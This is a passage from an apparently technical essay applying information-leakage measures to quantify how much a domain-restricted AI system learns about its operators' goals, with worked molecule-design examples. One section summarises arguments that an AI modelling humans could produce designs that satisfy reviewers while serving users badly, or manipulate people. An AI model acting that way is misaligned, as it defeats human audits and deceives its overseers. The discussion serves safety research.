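# Defining human goals as the secret in information leakage analysis

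## What leakage analysis measures, and why apply it to human goals

Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security that measures how much an observer can learn about a secret by watching what a system does. For example, the secret might be a password, and the observer might be someone at a login page who sees which guesses fail. Researchers call the amount learned the leakage and usually measure it in bits.

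An older and stricter standard, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider can see depend on the secret. Often a system cannot meet this standard and still do its job. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives two examples. Election officials have to publish the tally, which depends on votes that should stay secret. A password checker has to reject wrong passwords, and each rejection reveals that the password is not the one just typed. If a system has to leak some information to work, its designers need a way to tell a small leak from a large one.

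The same need arises with a less familiar kind of secret, the goal of a person using an AI system. A goal, or purpose, is what the person is trying to bring about by using the system.

Suppose an operator uses an AI system to design molecules, and we want to measure how much the operator's queries leak about their goal. The system is a domain-restricted AI, meaning that its developers built it to work on a technical subject without learning models of human beings. The queries specify structures to modify and properties to improve. The operator's purpose is either a medicine (A) or an industrial use (B), each with probability 1/2 before any query arrives. The queries reveal which purpose the operator has, and nothing else about what the operator wants.

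### From a secret to a number of bits

The secret, X, is a random variable. The observer does not know its value but can attach a probability to each value it might have. In the example X has two possible values, A and B. The prior is the probability distribution over those values before the observer sees anything, here 1/2 and 1/2. The observer is the AI system itself, since it receives the queries. (Security papers usually say "adversary", a word that presumes a hostility the molecule-design system need not have.)

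The channel connects the secret to the observer. It is a table with one row for each value of the secret and one column for each output. An "output" is anything the observer sees, so in this example the outputs are the operator's queries, even though an engineer would call them the AI's inputs. Each entry is the probability of that output given that value of the secret, and each row sums to 1.

| | Queries typical of a medicine | Queries typical of an industrial use |
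|---|---|---|
| Purpose A | 1 | 0 |
| Purpose B | 0 | 1 |

Given the prior and the channel, Bayes' theorem yields a posterior for each output y, the distribution p(x|y) that the observer should hold after seeing y. In the example, every posterior puts probability 1 on the operator's true purpose.

To turn this into a leakage figure the analyst needs a measure of uncertainty. The traditional one is Shannon entropy:

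H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)), summed over the values x

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019), in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, interpret this entropy as the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions someone needs to identify the secret. Two equally likely purposes take exactly one question, which matches the formula: 1/2 · log₂ 2 + 1/2 · log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A fair coin has the same entropy. Aarhus University's lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025) use the coin to show that entropy depends only on the probabilities of the values, not on what the values are. Replacing heads and tails with a medicine and an industrial use gives the same sum. The formula therefore can't be used to check whether A and B are a sensible way to divide up what operators want.

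After the observer sees the output, some uncertainty may remain. Conditional entropy averages it over the possible outputs:

H(X|Y) = Σ p(y) · H(X|Y = y), summed over the outputs y

Mutual information, which many authors also call Shannon leakage, is the difference between the uncertainty before and the uncertainty after:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

For the molecule designer nothing remains uncertain, so the leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

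By 2009 there was a near-consensus in the field that mutual information was the right definition of leakage. Smith's paper argued against it. In one instance of Smith's general case, the secret is a 64-bit number and every value is equally likely. One program publishes the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise publishes only a "1". A second program always publishes only the last nine bits. Mutual information is about 8.2 bits for the first program and 9 bits for the second, so the second is slightly worse by this measure. But someone watching the first program learns the entire secret one time in eight, while someone watching the second must still guess 55 bits and has a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance of getting them right in a single guess. If the worry is that an observer will guess the secret, mutual information ranks the two programs in the wrong order.

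Smith's remedy was to start from the guess. Bayes vulnerability is the probability that the observer's single best guess is right. Before any output it is just the largest probability in the prior:

V(X) = max p(x), over the values x

After the output, it is the average over outputs of the largest probability in each posterior:

V(X|Y) = Σ p(y) · max p(x|y)

Min-entropy leakage puts the improvement on a scale of bits:

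min-entropy leakage = log₂( V(X|Y) / V(X) )

On this measure, the program that publishes one number in eight leaks about 61 bits and the other program still leaks 9, which fits the threat much better. For the molecule designer, the best guess is right half the time before the queries and every time afterward, so the leakage is log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit, the same as on the other measure.

The two measures agree here because the purposes are equally likely, which is when Smith notes that Shannon entropy and min-entropy coincide, and because the queries then remove all the uncertainty. They no longer agree if the queries only partly reveal the purpose. Suppose that each purpose produces its own typical queries three times in four and queries typical of the other purpose one time in four, with the prior still even. After a query, the observer assigns probability 3/4 to one purpose and 1/4 to the other.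 That distribution has 0.81 bits of entropy, so the mutual information is 0.19 bits. The chance that the observer's best guess is right rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits, about three times the mutual information.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Mutual information measures how much the observer's uncertainty falls on average, and min-entropy leakage measures how much more likely the observer is to guess the secret in one try. Other observers might have three guesses, lose something by guessing wrong, or care only about some property of the secret. For such cases Alvim and colleagues use a gain function, a table of how much each possible action is worth to the observer under each value of the secret, and they argue that no single measure suits every situation. A leakage figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst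 names the measure used.

All of these measures also share the standard assumption that the observer knows the channel and the prior and can do whatever computation the inference requires. Smith calls this a worst-case viewpoint. The 1 bit is what an ideal reasoner could learn from the queries, and an actual molecule-design system might extract less of it, or none.

### Why treat a goal as the secret

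For most software, the operator's purpose is at most a private matter. The case for measuring it in AI systems comes from a debate about how much these systems should know about people.

In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* for caution about advanced AI designs that use human models. They use the term to mean a system's learned picture of human preferences, thinking or behaviour, such as an accurate predictor of which outcomes people would approve of. Much of the research on making AI safe relies on such models, because human values are hard to write down and a system can learn them from people instead. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more work on systems that don't use human models.

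Their main argument is that when an AI models humans, human audits of its work become less independent. Imagine that a very capable AI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its operators first try the AI on data from invented cities, and they like the designs it produces. If the AI has detailed information about transit but none about people, it had no way to optimize for approval, so a design that looks good probably is good. If it has a model of what people approve of, it may have found a design that satisfies the reviewers but serves passengers badly. This risk is greatest where attractive bad designs are easier to produce than good ones. In information-theoretic terms, human modelling raises the mutual information between the AI's outputs and the human judgement that is supposed to check them. They concede that avoiding human models doesn't entirely remove the problem, because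 people who reject bad designs and debug the system until they like the results are also selecting, more weakly, for designs that fool them.

Any first attempt at a powerful system may also contain errors, and Kumar and Garrabrant would rather the resulting misbehaviour had nothing to do with human preferences. Their toy example is a flipped sign that makes a system work against its goal. This would be a nuisance if the goal were solving puzzles, but could produce the worst outcomes if the goal were giving people what they want. A system with a good model of human psychology is also closer to being able to manipulate people, since the same knowledge shows which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. And if a system aims to satisfy human values, outsiders can threaten those values to extort something from it. Kumar and Garrabrant add two worries that are more speculative: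 detailed models of people might themselves be beings whose suffering matters, and they might contain agents with aims of their own, though the two think human modelling raises this last risk only slightly.

They also set out much of the case for using human models, which is strong too. It is hard to see what to do with a powerful system that knows nothing about people. Even if it can prove theorems or manufacture things atom by atom, somebody still has to work out how to use those abilities to bring about a good future, and has to specify every task without the system's help in working out what they meant. Explicit specifications tend to leave out things that people care about. Human models may also perform better at many jobs. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objects that avoiding human models also means giving up some human oversight, because a system whose reasoning people supervise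 will learn about people from the supervision. He thinks that oversight could make systems much safer, and that a successful path with very little human modelling is unlikely.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim that their arguments are decisive. A developer who accepts them can leave novels, forum posts and psychology textbooks out of the molecule designer's training data. But the system must still use its queries to be useful, and somebody with a purpose writes every one of them. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even seemingly independent tasks "leak at least a little information about their origins in human ...", and that a set of puzzles contains information about whoever designed the puzzles. They do not quantify this leakage.

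One bit about whether a customer wants a medicine is far less information than a model of human psychology, and it would not help a system flatter a reviewer. But a system may have many operators, and each may send thousands of queries. A developer who wants to claim that the molecule designer learns almost nothing about people therefore needs to measure how much it learns. Leakage analysis is the obvious tool, provided that its definitions apply.

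### A password comes with a list

In the textbook chapter *Modeling secrets*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2020) start by asking what a secret is. Their uncontroversial examples are a user's password, social security number and current location.

Passwords are uncontroversial as secrets partly because the login system, rather than the analyst, determines the possible values. It accepts only strings of certain characters up to a certain length, so the analyst could in principle list them all. The analyst can also compute a prior. Alvim, Mardziel and Hicks (2017), in *Quantifying vulnerability of secret generation using hyper-distributions (extended version)*, describe an observer who obtains a large collection of passwords without the users' names and uses each password's relative frequency as its probability. They argue that this prior discards useful structure, but two people with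 the same collection would compute the same one.

Goals have no equivalent of a login page, which checks whether a password is valid. The molecule designer accepts or rejects queries, but it has no field in which the operator must enter a valid purpose. A chemist asked what a molecule is for might say that it blocks a certain enzyme, treats a disease, or keeps the laboratory funded for another year, and all three can be true at once. No one has a file of a million goals comparable to the file of a million passwords, so someone has to infer people's goals from their queries.

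The formulas can be applied only after this work is done. Smith assumes that the secret has a finite set of possible values, that each has a probability above zero, and that the prior is public knowledge. These assumptions are easy to meet for a password because the login system supplies what they require. For a goal, the analyst has to supply it. In the molecule example, two equally likely purposes were simply stipulated.

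In a real case, the analyst has to make three decisions. The first is whether a value of X is the product the operator is making, the reason for making it, or the state of the world the operator hopes will follow. The second is how finely to divide the possibilities, since purpose B could as easily be a dozen separate industrial uses. The third is what prior to use, and whether its probabilities describe the operators themselves or only what the observer believes about them.

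## What can count as a value of the secret

The formulas of leakage analysis put four conditions on the secret. Its values must exclude each other, so that an operator never has two of them. They must cover every case, so that an operator always has one. The value must exist before the output appears. And the secret and the output must have a joint distribution, which the analyst gets by multiplying the prior by the channel:

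p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

A list of goals that breaks these conditions still yields a number, because the arithmetic works on any table, but the number won't mean much. Suppose an analyst describes the chemist's goals as three separate values, "blocks an enzyme", "treats a disease" and "keeps the laboratory funded", each with probability 1/3, when the same molecule does all three. The probabilities must sum to 1, so a query that makes "blocks an enzyme" more likely has to make at least one of the other two less likely. Evidence that the molecule blocks an enzyme may then wrongly count as evidence that it doesn't treat a disease.

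An analyst could write a goal down as the text of a query, a task label, a target state of the world, a reward function or a description in ordinary words, but each of these has problems.

### Query text, task labels and target states

If the secret is the text of the query, nobody disputes its value, but the secret is also the output. The observer therefore learns it completely, and the leakage equals the entropy of the queries, whatever the operators want. Suppose that operators of the molecule designer choose with equal probability among 1,024 queries, of which 512 are typical of a medicine and 512 of an industrial use. The leakage about the text is 10 bits, but only 1 of them is about the purpose. The other 9 bits distinguish between queries typical of the same purpose.

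The 10 bits are useful as an upper limit on the leakage. The mutual information between any goal and the queries can't exceed the entropy of the queries, so a developer can bound the leakage without deciding what a goal is, though the limit will usually be far too high to reassure anyone.

A task label, such as "drug design" or "dye chemistry", comes from a finite list. The values exclude each other if the labeller has to pick exactly one, and they cover every case if the list includes a catch-all such as "other". These are facts about the labeller's instructions rather than about the operators. A chemist with two purposes still has two purposes after the labeller has picked one of them. Labels also tend to describe the task and leave the purpose open, since "find a cheaper synthesis" fits a medicine and a pesticide equally well. (Experiments with fixed lists, which a later section covers,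 show what happens when the true goal is missing.)

A target state describes how the world should be once the person has succeeded, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a goal. But an operator who wants a stable painkiller would accept any of a large set of molecules, so the value of the secret should be the whole set of acceptable outcomes. Two such sets can overlap and still be different values. The drawback is that using sets greatly increases the number of possible values, since ten candidate molecules give 1,023 non-empty sets.

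The secret has to be the operator's intended outcome rather than the actual one, because the molecule they end up with depends on answers the system gives after the query. A set of acceptable outcomes leaves out how the operator would trade a little potency for fewer side effects, and what they would do if nothing in the set turned out to be possible. A reward function includes this information.

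### Reward functions and what behaviour leaves open

A reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Later rewards count for less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step into the future, and the return is the discounted total. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to infer someone's reward function from their behaviour.

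The trouble is that many different reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doubles every return, so whatever was best before is still best. A less obvious change is potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and add the discounted change in potential to each reward:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

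Over a whole course of action, nearly all the added terms cancel. The potential of each state enters once with a plus sign, when the person arrives, and once with a minus sign at the same discount, when the person leaves. Only the potential of the starting state remains:

Σ γᵗ · [γ · Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀), summed over the steps t

Potential-based shaping changes the total reward of every course of action from the same start by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this shaping always preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that any change to the rewards other than scaling and this shaping may alter which policy is best, unless one assumes more about the environment.

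Two equivalent reward functions can look quite different. For example, an operator can either search for a lead (a promising molecule that becomes a drug at the next step) or make a dye and stop. The discount factor is 1/2.

| | Drug is the end | Same, with a potential of 6 on the lead | Lead is the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for finding the lead | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Reward for turning it into a drug | 8 | 2 | 0 |
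| Reward for making the dye | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Return from searching for a lead | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An operator with any of these reward functions searches for a lead, because 4 is more than 3. As long as the operator acts optimally, no number of observations in this environment will reveal which column is the true one.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much uncertainty about the reward function remains after seeing different kinds of data. They group together all the reward functions that would generate the same data, and call the grouping an invariance partition. Optimal behaviour gives large groups, since it can't distinguish between reward functions that make the same actions optimal. The groups are smaller under Boltzmann rationality, the standard model of behaviour with random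 error, in which people take better actions more often and make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. The error rate then reveals the scale of the rewards, but shaping the rewards still leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Human comparisons between pieces of behaviour can also reveal more when they are noisy. If people compare short fragments with Boltzmann noise, infinite data determines the reward for every step that can occur, though Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form. Comparisons without noise reveal less, because a perfectly reliable judge shows only which fragment is better and not by how much.

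So if an analyst wants to use reward functions, the secret should be the equivalence class and not the individual function. Let [R] be the class that contains R. When the queries depend on R only through its class, the mutual information is the same either way:

I(R;Y) = I([R];Y)

But the entropy of R also includes the uncertainty about which member of the class is the true one, and no query can reduce that uncertainty. An observer who had learned everything that behaviour can reveal about an operator's goals would still appear largely ignorant and would have almost no chance of guessing the exact function.

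Equivalence classes depend on the environment. Suppose leads stop turning into drugs, and an operator who finds one keeps it. The operator who wants a drug now gets nothing from the lead and makes the dye. The operator with the shaped rewards makes the dye too, because finding the lead gives a reward of 3, but the formula subtracts 3 for every further step of holding it, and the discounted subtractions cancel the whole gain. The operator who wants the lead for its own sake still gets 4 and still searches. Two operators who were in the same class in the old environment are therefore in different classes in the new one.

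Skalse and colleagues proved a much stronger version. They consider any data that one could compute from the long-run values of actions, which covers most behaviour. A reward function can fit all such data from one environment and still imply any expected rewards for actions whose consequences differ in another environment. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the state a person arrives in. A developer might therefore find that the molecule designer completely leaks its operators' goal class but still know little about what those operators would do outside molecule design.

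### When people make mistakes

The operators in the table all act optimally for their rewards. Real people forget things, plan badly and misjudge odds in systematic ways. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer about a person's rewards without assuming how rational that person is.

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Even when the observer knows the environment and the person's entire policy, behaviour alone can't rule out any goal. For every reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour, even if it is one that ignores rewards and always behaves that way.

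The usual solution to this sort of problem is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the object. They show that the simplest explanations of a human policy include implausible ones. In one, the person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit. In another, the person is rewarded for whatever they do and greedily maximises that reward. In a third, the person is penalised for whatever they do and greedily minimises their reward. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite, in which the person wants exactly the reverse and plans exactly backward. Its program is barely longer, since it only adds two minus signs.

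A sensible explanation, by contrast, is probably long. It must specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, including why irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim informally and state it as a conjecture. They also assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. But the mirror image is a problem for leakage analysis even if the conjecture is false.

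It matters because the channel depends on the planner as well as the goal. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, the probability of a policy π given a reward function R is

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R, p) · P(p), summed over the planners p

and it has no value until somebody assigns a probability P(p) to each planner. Put numbers on this for the molecule designer, with its two equally likely purposes. Suppose that an operator sends queries that suit their own purpose with probability q, and queries that suit the other purpose otherwise. Half of all queries look like medicine queries whatever q is, so the logs can't reveal it. The leakage is 1 bit with q = 1 and 0.19 bits with q = 3/4, as before, and it falls to zero with q = 1/2. Three analysts could report these three figures from the same logs.

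It is implausible that chemists who want medicines ask for dyes half the time. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly judge one another's goals and often agree. They conclude that people share assumptions about which goals and mistakes are normal, and that these "normative assumptions" don't come from observation. An analyst can adopt such assumptions too, but should state them. Asking operators what they want adds evidence that their behaviour doesn't provide, but it doesn't fully settle what their goals are, because people's judgements of their own values shift with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

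Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a mixed but fairly hopeful answer to how accurate assumptions about human behaviour need to be. They proved that when actions are continuous, a model of human behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still lead to a very wrong reward function. However, their proof places the model's errors at exactly the actions in the data, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

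Under a milder condition, roughly that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a chocolate lover switch to vanilla, the expected error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model. Some simple navigation problems violate this condition. In experiments on grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with both simulated biases and real human play, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determines a unique reward function, so their results don't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The results do suggest that a model of the right kind doesn't have to be perfect.

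### Goals on a continuous scale

Some goals are quantities, as when an operator wants a compound that melts at a particular temperature. Temperature is continuous, so the usual remedy is to divide the scale into bins of width Δ and treat each bin as a value of the secret.

Let f(x) be the probability density of the target. A narrow bin around xᵢ has probability of about f(xᵢ) · Δ. Putting this into Shannon's formula gives

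H(X_Δ) ≈ Σ f(xᵢ) · Δ · log₂( 1 / (f(xᵢ) · Δ) ) ≈ h(X) + log₂(1/Δ)

where h(X), the differential entropy, is the integral of f(x) · log₂(1/f(x)) and doesn't involve the bins. Halving the width raises log₂(1/Δ) by exactly 1. So each halving adds about one bit, and the entropy grows without limit as the bins shrink. If the goal has d properties, such as melting point, solubility and price, halving the width on every scale adds about d bits.

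The mutual information behaves better. The uncertainty that remains after the output contains the same term, so it cancels:

I(X_Δ;Y) ≈ [h(X) + log₂(1/Δ)] − [h(X|Y) + log₂(1/Δ)] = h(X) − h(X|Y)

For example, suppose the target melting point is equally likely to be anywhere in a 64-degree range, and an operator's queries reveal only which 8-degree band contains it.

| Bin width (degrees) | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy after (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
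|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Once the bins are as fine as the queries, refining them further doesn't change the leakage. With smoother noise, the leakage approaches a limit as the bins shrink. If the target follows a normal distribution with variance σ² and the query reports it with independent normal noise of variance τ², the limit is ½ · log₂(1 + σ²/τ²). A target with 15 times the variance of the noise therefore leaks 2 bits. Min-entropy leakage has the same limit in this case, because the bin width cancels from the ratio of the two guessing probabilities.

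The percentage of the secret that leaks has no such limit. In the table, the queries reveal all of the operator's goal when the bins are 8 degrees wide and half of it when they are 1 degree wide. For a continuous goal, a claim that a system "learns only half of what users want" is therefore meaningless unless the analyst gives the bin width.

The limit also exists only if there is some noise. If an operator types the exact target and the analyst treats that number as the goal, the mutual information equals the entropy and rises by one bit with every halving of the interval. But a chemist who types 143 degrees may have been just as happy with 142. Some of the noise arises when people turn what they want into a number. Query logs don't record this noise, so the analyst has to estimate it.

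### Goals in words

People usually state their goals in sentences, but an analyst who treats each different string as a value of the secret will count differences in wording as differences in purpose. For example, "an antimalarial", "a drug against malaria" and "something to treat malaria patients" would be three values, even though they express the same goal.

The same problem arises in measuring a language model's uncertainty about an answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy for this purpose in 2023. They sample several answers to one question and group those that mean the same. Two answers go in the same group if a second model, trained to detect entailment, classifies each as entailing the other in the context of the question. They then compute entropy over the groups instead of the strings. If "an antimalarial" and "a drug against malaria" each have probability 1/4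 and "a textile dye" has 1/2, the strings have 1.5 bits of entropy and the meanings have 1 bit.

Grouping by mutual entailment works well for paraphrases but less well for goals that differ in detail. "A drug against malaria" entails "a drug against a parasite" but not the other way round, so the method would put them in separate groups. Yet the goals don't exclude each other, because anyone with the narrower goal also has the broader one. The analyst still has to decide how detailed the descriptions should be and rewrite them all at that level.

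Whoever builds the judge also decides when two values count as the same. Rollings, O'Sullivan and Kulshrestha (2023), in *Secret-Keeping in Question Answering*, built a filter to stop a question-answering system from disclosing listed secrets. It converts the system's answer and the secret answer into vectors and blocks the system's answer if their cosine similarity is above 0.5. As the number of secrets grew from 1 to 32, the share of harmless answers that the filter blocked rose from about 1% to 4%. Rollings and colleagues attribute this to the similarity measure, which tended to match different names, dates and numbers that had similar patterns. A judge that used this measure could also treat a compound that melts at 140 degrees and one that melts at 240 degrees as the same.

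Defining values by a similarity threshold can also fail to divide the descriptions into separate groups. Description A may be close enough to B, and B close enough to C, while A and C are too far apart, so the analyst needs an extra rule to decide where B goes. Mutual entailment avoids this problem in principle, though a model's judgements of it can be inconsistent. A human judge could do the grouping instead, but two chemists might well disagree about whether a painkiller for people and a painkiller for horses are the same goal, and the answer depends on what the operator would mind the observer knowing.

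### Several goals at once, and goals within goals

If an operator can have several goals at once, each value of the secret has to be a combination of goals. For example, a chemist may want any, all or none of three things: to help patients, to publish a paper and to please an investor. These three goals make eight combinations, and exactly one is true of any given chemist, so the values again meet the conditions on the secret. However, twenty goals make more than a million combinations, and each needs a probability.

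Reinforcement learning researchers often keep several objectives separate by describing the reward as a vector with one component for each objective, as Mannion, Devlin and colleagues do in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. A vector is a single value, so it can be the secret if the analyst also includes how the person weighs the components. The weights matter because two chemists who care about patients and investors in opposite proportions will often send different queries.

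Adding up the leakage about each purpose separately can overstate or understate the leakage about the combination. Suppose the chemist is equally likely to have both of two purposes or neither, and the queries reveal which. The queries leak 1 bit about each purpose, for a sum of 2 bits, but only 1 bit about the combination. Now suppose the two purposes are independent, each with probability 1/2, and the queries reveal only whether the chemist has exactly one of them. The queries then leak nothing about either purpose alone, but 1 bit about the combination.

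Nested goals are more common still. The chemist blocks the enzyme in order to treat the disease, and treats the disease in order to keep the laboratory open. The analyst can pick one level of this chain or use the whole chain as the value. The chain rule for mutual information shows how the choices relate:

I(step, end; Y) = I(step; Y) + I(end; Y | step)

Suppose an operator is equally likely to want to block enzyme E or enzyme F, and the queries reveal which. Three-quarters of the operators who block E are making a medicine and the rest a pesticide, while for F the proportions are reversed. The queries then leak 1 bit about the step (which enzyme to block) but only 0.19 bits about the end (medicine or pesticide). If the end affects the queries only through the choice of enzyme, they reveal nothing more about it once the enzyme is known, so the whole chain also leaks 1 bit. A developer who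 reports only the 0.19 bits is telling the truth, but the figure would mislead a competitor who wanted to know the enzyme.

Nested goals work differently with reward functions. Ng and colleagues give a method for building potentials from subgoals, which gives a learner credit for each intermediate step without changing what is best to do. In the drug example, the credit for finding a lead was a shaping term of this kind, so the shaped function belonged to the same class as the original. A step that matters only because of what follows is therefore not a separate value of the secret. A chemist who wants the lead for its own sake has a different goal, but shows it only when the drug is unattainable.

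### Goals that change during use

Many models of leakage allow long interactions but only one secret. In *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, for instance, an observer asks a system a series of questions, choosing each based on earlier answers, and every answer depends on the same fixed X. This model doesn't fit a laboratory that finishes work on a painkiller and starts on a dye, because the laboratory's goal changes.

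*Quantifying Information Flow for Dynamic Secrets* (Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues) lets the secret change over time. At each time step, a new secret value is generated, the observer supplies an input, and the system produces an output that the observer can see. A strategy generates each new secret from the earlier secrets, inputs and outputs. The strategy may itself be random, and the observer may know only the probability of each possible strategy.

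For an AI system, the secret at each step is the operator's current goal, the outputs are the operator's queries, and the observer's inputs are the system's replies. A goal may therefore depend on earlier replies. For example, a chemist who wanted to make a painkiller may read in a reply that the molecule makes an excellent dye and decide to sell it as one. The goal at each step still exists before that step's query, so the timing condition holds for each step.

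The analyst must then say which goal the leakage figure concerns. Mardziel and colleagues list four targets: the current secret, the secret at a particular past time, the whole history, and the strategy that produces the changes. The strategy might be a company's habit of following every human medicine with a veterinary version. An observer who learns this habit can predict the next goal before the company sends any query about it.

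Experiments in which police search for a drug dealer's stash show how much these choices matter. In one experiment, the stash is in one of eight places and moves at random every four steps. If the police have to raid at a fixed time, their chance of success drops whenever the stash has just moved. If they can wait for a good moment, their chance never falls as the available time grows. An AI system with stored conversations is like the police who can wait.

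In another experiment the stash stays in one place, and the police learn from each stakeout whether it is to the east or west. Police who choose each location based on earlier results can halve the possibilities every time, and they do much better than they would with any fixed plan. Clarifying questions can narrow down operators' goals in the same way, so an AI system that asks such questions may learn those goals much faster than one that only receives queries.

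Mardziel and colleagues built a case in which a goal is easier to learn when it changes more often. Gangs hide their stashes in five buildings with 24 floors each. Each gang uses the same floor in every building and moves its stash between buildings in its own fixed order. The police see the building but never the floor. If the stash never moved, they would have 1 chance in 24 of naming the right floor, however long they watched. But each move reveals part of the order, the order identifies the gang, and the gang determines the floor. If every stakeout succeeded, police would need 4 observations when the stash moves at every step and 20 when it moves every fifth step.

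The result holds only if the goals change according to a pattern. People's goals often do, because the same person or firm chooses them all. In later work on passwords, Alvim and colleagues similarly treat the user's strategy for generating a secret as something an observer may know about.

### Making the analyst declare the secrets

Each of these representations requires someone to decide which differences between goals matter. Pufferfish, an approach to privacy that Kifer and Machanavajjhala published in 2014, makes that decision part of the privacy definition. An expert in the field lists the potential secrets, which are statements that someone might want to protect, and the pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart. The expert also gives a set of probability distributions that might plausibly describe the data, instead of a single prior.

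A system satisfies Pufferfish with parameter ε if, for every output y, every listed pair (sᵢ, sⱼ) and every listed distribution θ that gives both secrets a positive probability,

P(y | sᵢ, θ) ≤ e^ε · P(y | sⱼ, θ)

and the same holds with sᵢ and sⱼ exchanged. By Bayes' theorem, no output can then multiply or divide the observer's odds between the two secrets by more than e^ε. In the version of the molecule designer where each purpose produces its typical queries three times in four, a query is three times as likely under one purpose as under the other. So ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the queries reveal the purpose completely, no finite ε is large enough.

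Pufferfish is attractive for human goals because its conditions apply to pairs of secrets, not to a single list of all of them. The two secrets in a pair must exclude each other, but they don't have to cover every case, and secrets in different pairs can overlap. The analyst can pair "treats a disease" with "does not treat a disease", and "keeps the laboratory funded" with "does not keep the laboratory funded", without assuming that a chemist has only one of these purposes. However, Pufferfish protects only the listed pairs. If nobody listed medicines and pesticides as a pair, a system can satisfy the definition and still reveal which of the two an operator is making.

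Pairs are awkward for continuous goals, where neighbouring values barely differ. *Persuasive Privacy* (Bon, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) starts from the harm instead. The data holder declares a privacy function, which gives the holder's level of privacy for each decision the receiver might make and each true value. The receiver updates a prior by Bayes' theorem and, in the worst case, makes the most damaging decision available.

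In one example from Bon and colleagues, the receiver names an interval, and the holder loses privacy if the interval contains the true value and is no longer than s. An operator keeping a melting point secret would set s to 10 degrees if it would do harm for a competitor to narrow the value down to a 10-degree range, but not to a wider one. The holder accepts a way of releasing data only if, with high probability, the release worsens the privacy score by no more than a stated amount. Bon and colleagues designed the framework to also cover releases without random noise, which suits operators who simply type what they want.

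## How the fineness of the division changes the number

In the molecule-design example, purpose B is "an industrial use". An analyst could keep it as one value of the secret, or split it into dyes, lubricants, cosmetics ingredients and so on. Refining means splitting a value into several, coarsening means merging several into one, and granularity is how finely the list divides goals. Depending on the measure, refining the list can raise the reported leakage, lower it or leave it unchanged, even though what operators type and what the system could work out from it stay the same.

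### What refining does to entropy and mutual information

Let X be the fine goal and T a coarse label that X determines, such as "medicine" or "industrial use". The probability of a fine goal is the probability of its label times the probability of the goal given the label, p(x) = p(t) · p(x|t). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so averaging log₂(1/p(x)) over all the values gives the chain rule for entropy:

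H(X) = H(T) + H(X|T)

The uncertainty about the fine goal, H(X), is the uncertainty about the label, H(T), plus the uncertainty that remains once the label is known, H(X|T). Since H(X|T) can't be negative, refining the division never lowers the entropy. Suppose medicines have probability 1/2, while cosmetics ingredients and lubricants, which share the label "industrial use", have 1/4 each. The label has 1 bit of entropy. For the half of operators labeled "industrial use", identifying the fine goal takes one more yes-or-no question, so H(X|T) is 1/2 bit and H(X) is 1.5 bits.

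The chain rule for mutual information from the nested-goals example has the same form:

I(X;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T)

The last term measures how much the queries reveal about the fine goal to someone who already knows the label. It can't be negative either, so the mutual information about a coarse label never exceeds the mutual information about the fine goal. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing a variable can't add information about something else. If the queries in the example reveal the exact product, they leak 1.5 bits about the fine goal and only 1 bit about the label.

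The gap can be much wider when the label groups together goals that the queries separate. If the queries reveal only whether the product is a medicine, they leak 1 bit about the three-way goal. A regulator who cares whether the product goes in or on the human body would group cosmetics with medicines. The queries leak 0.31 bits about that label, because when they show that the product is not a medicine, it could still be a cosmetic or an industrial product.

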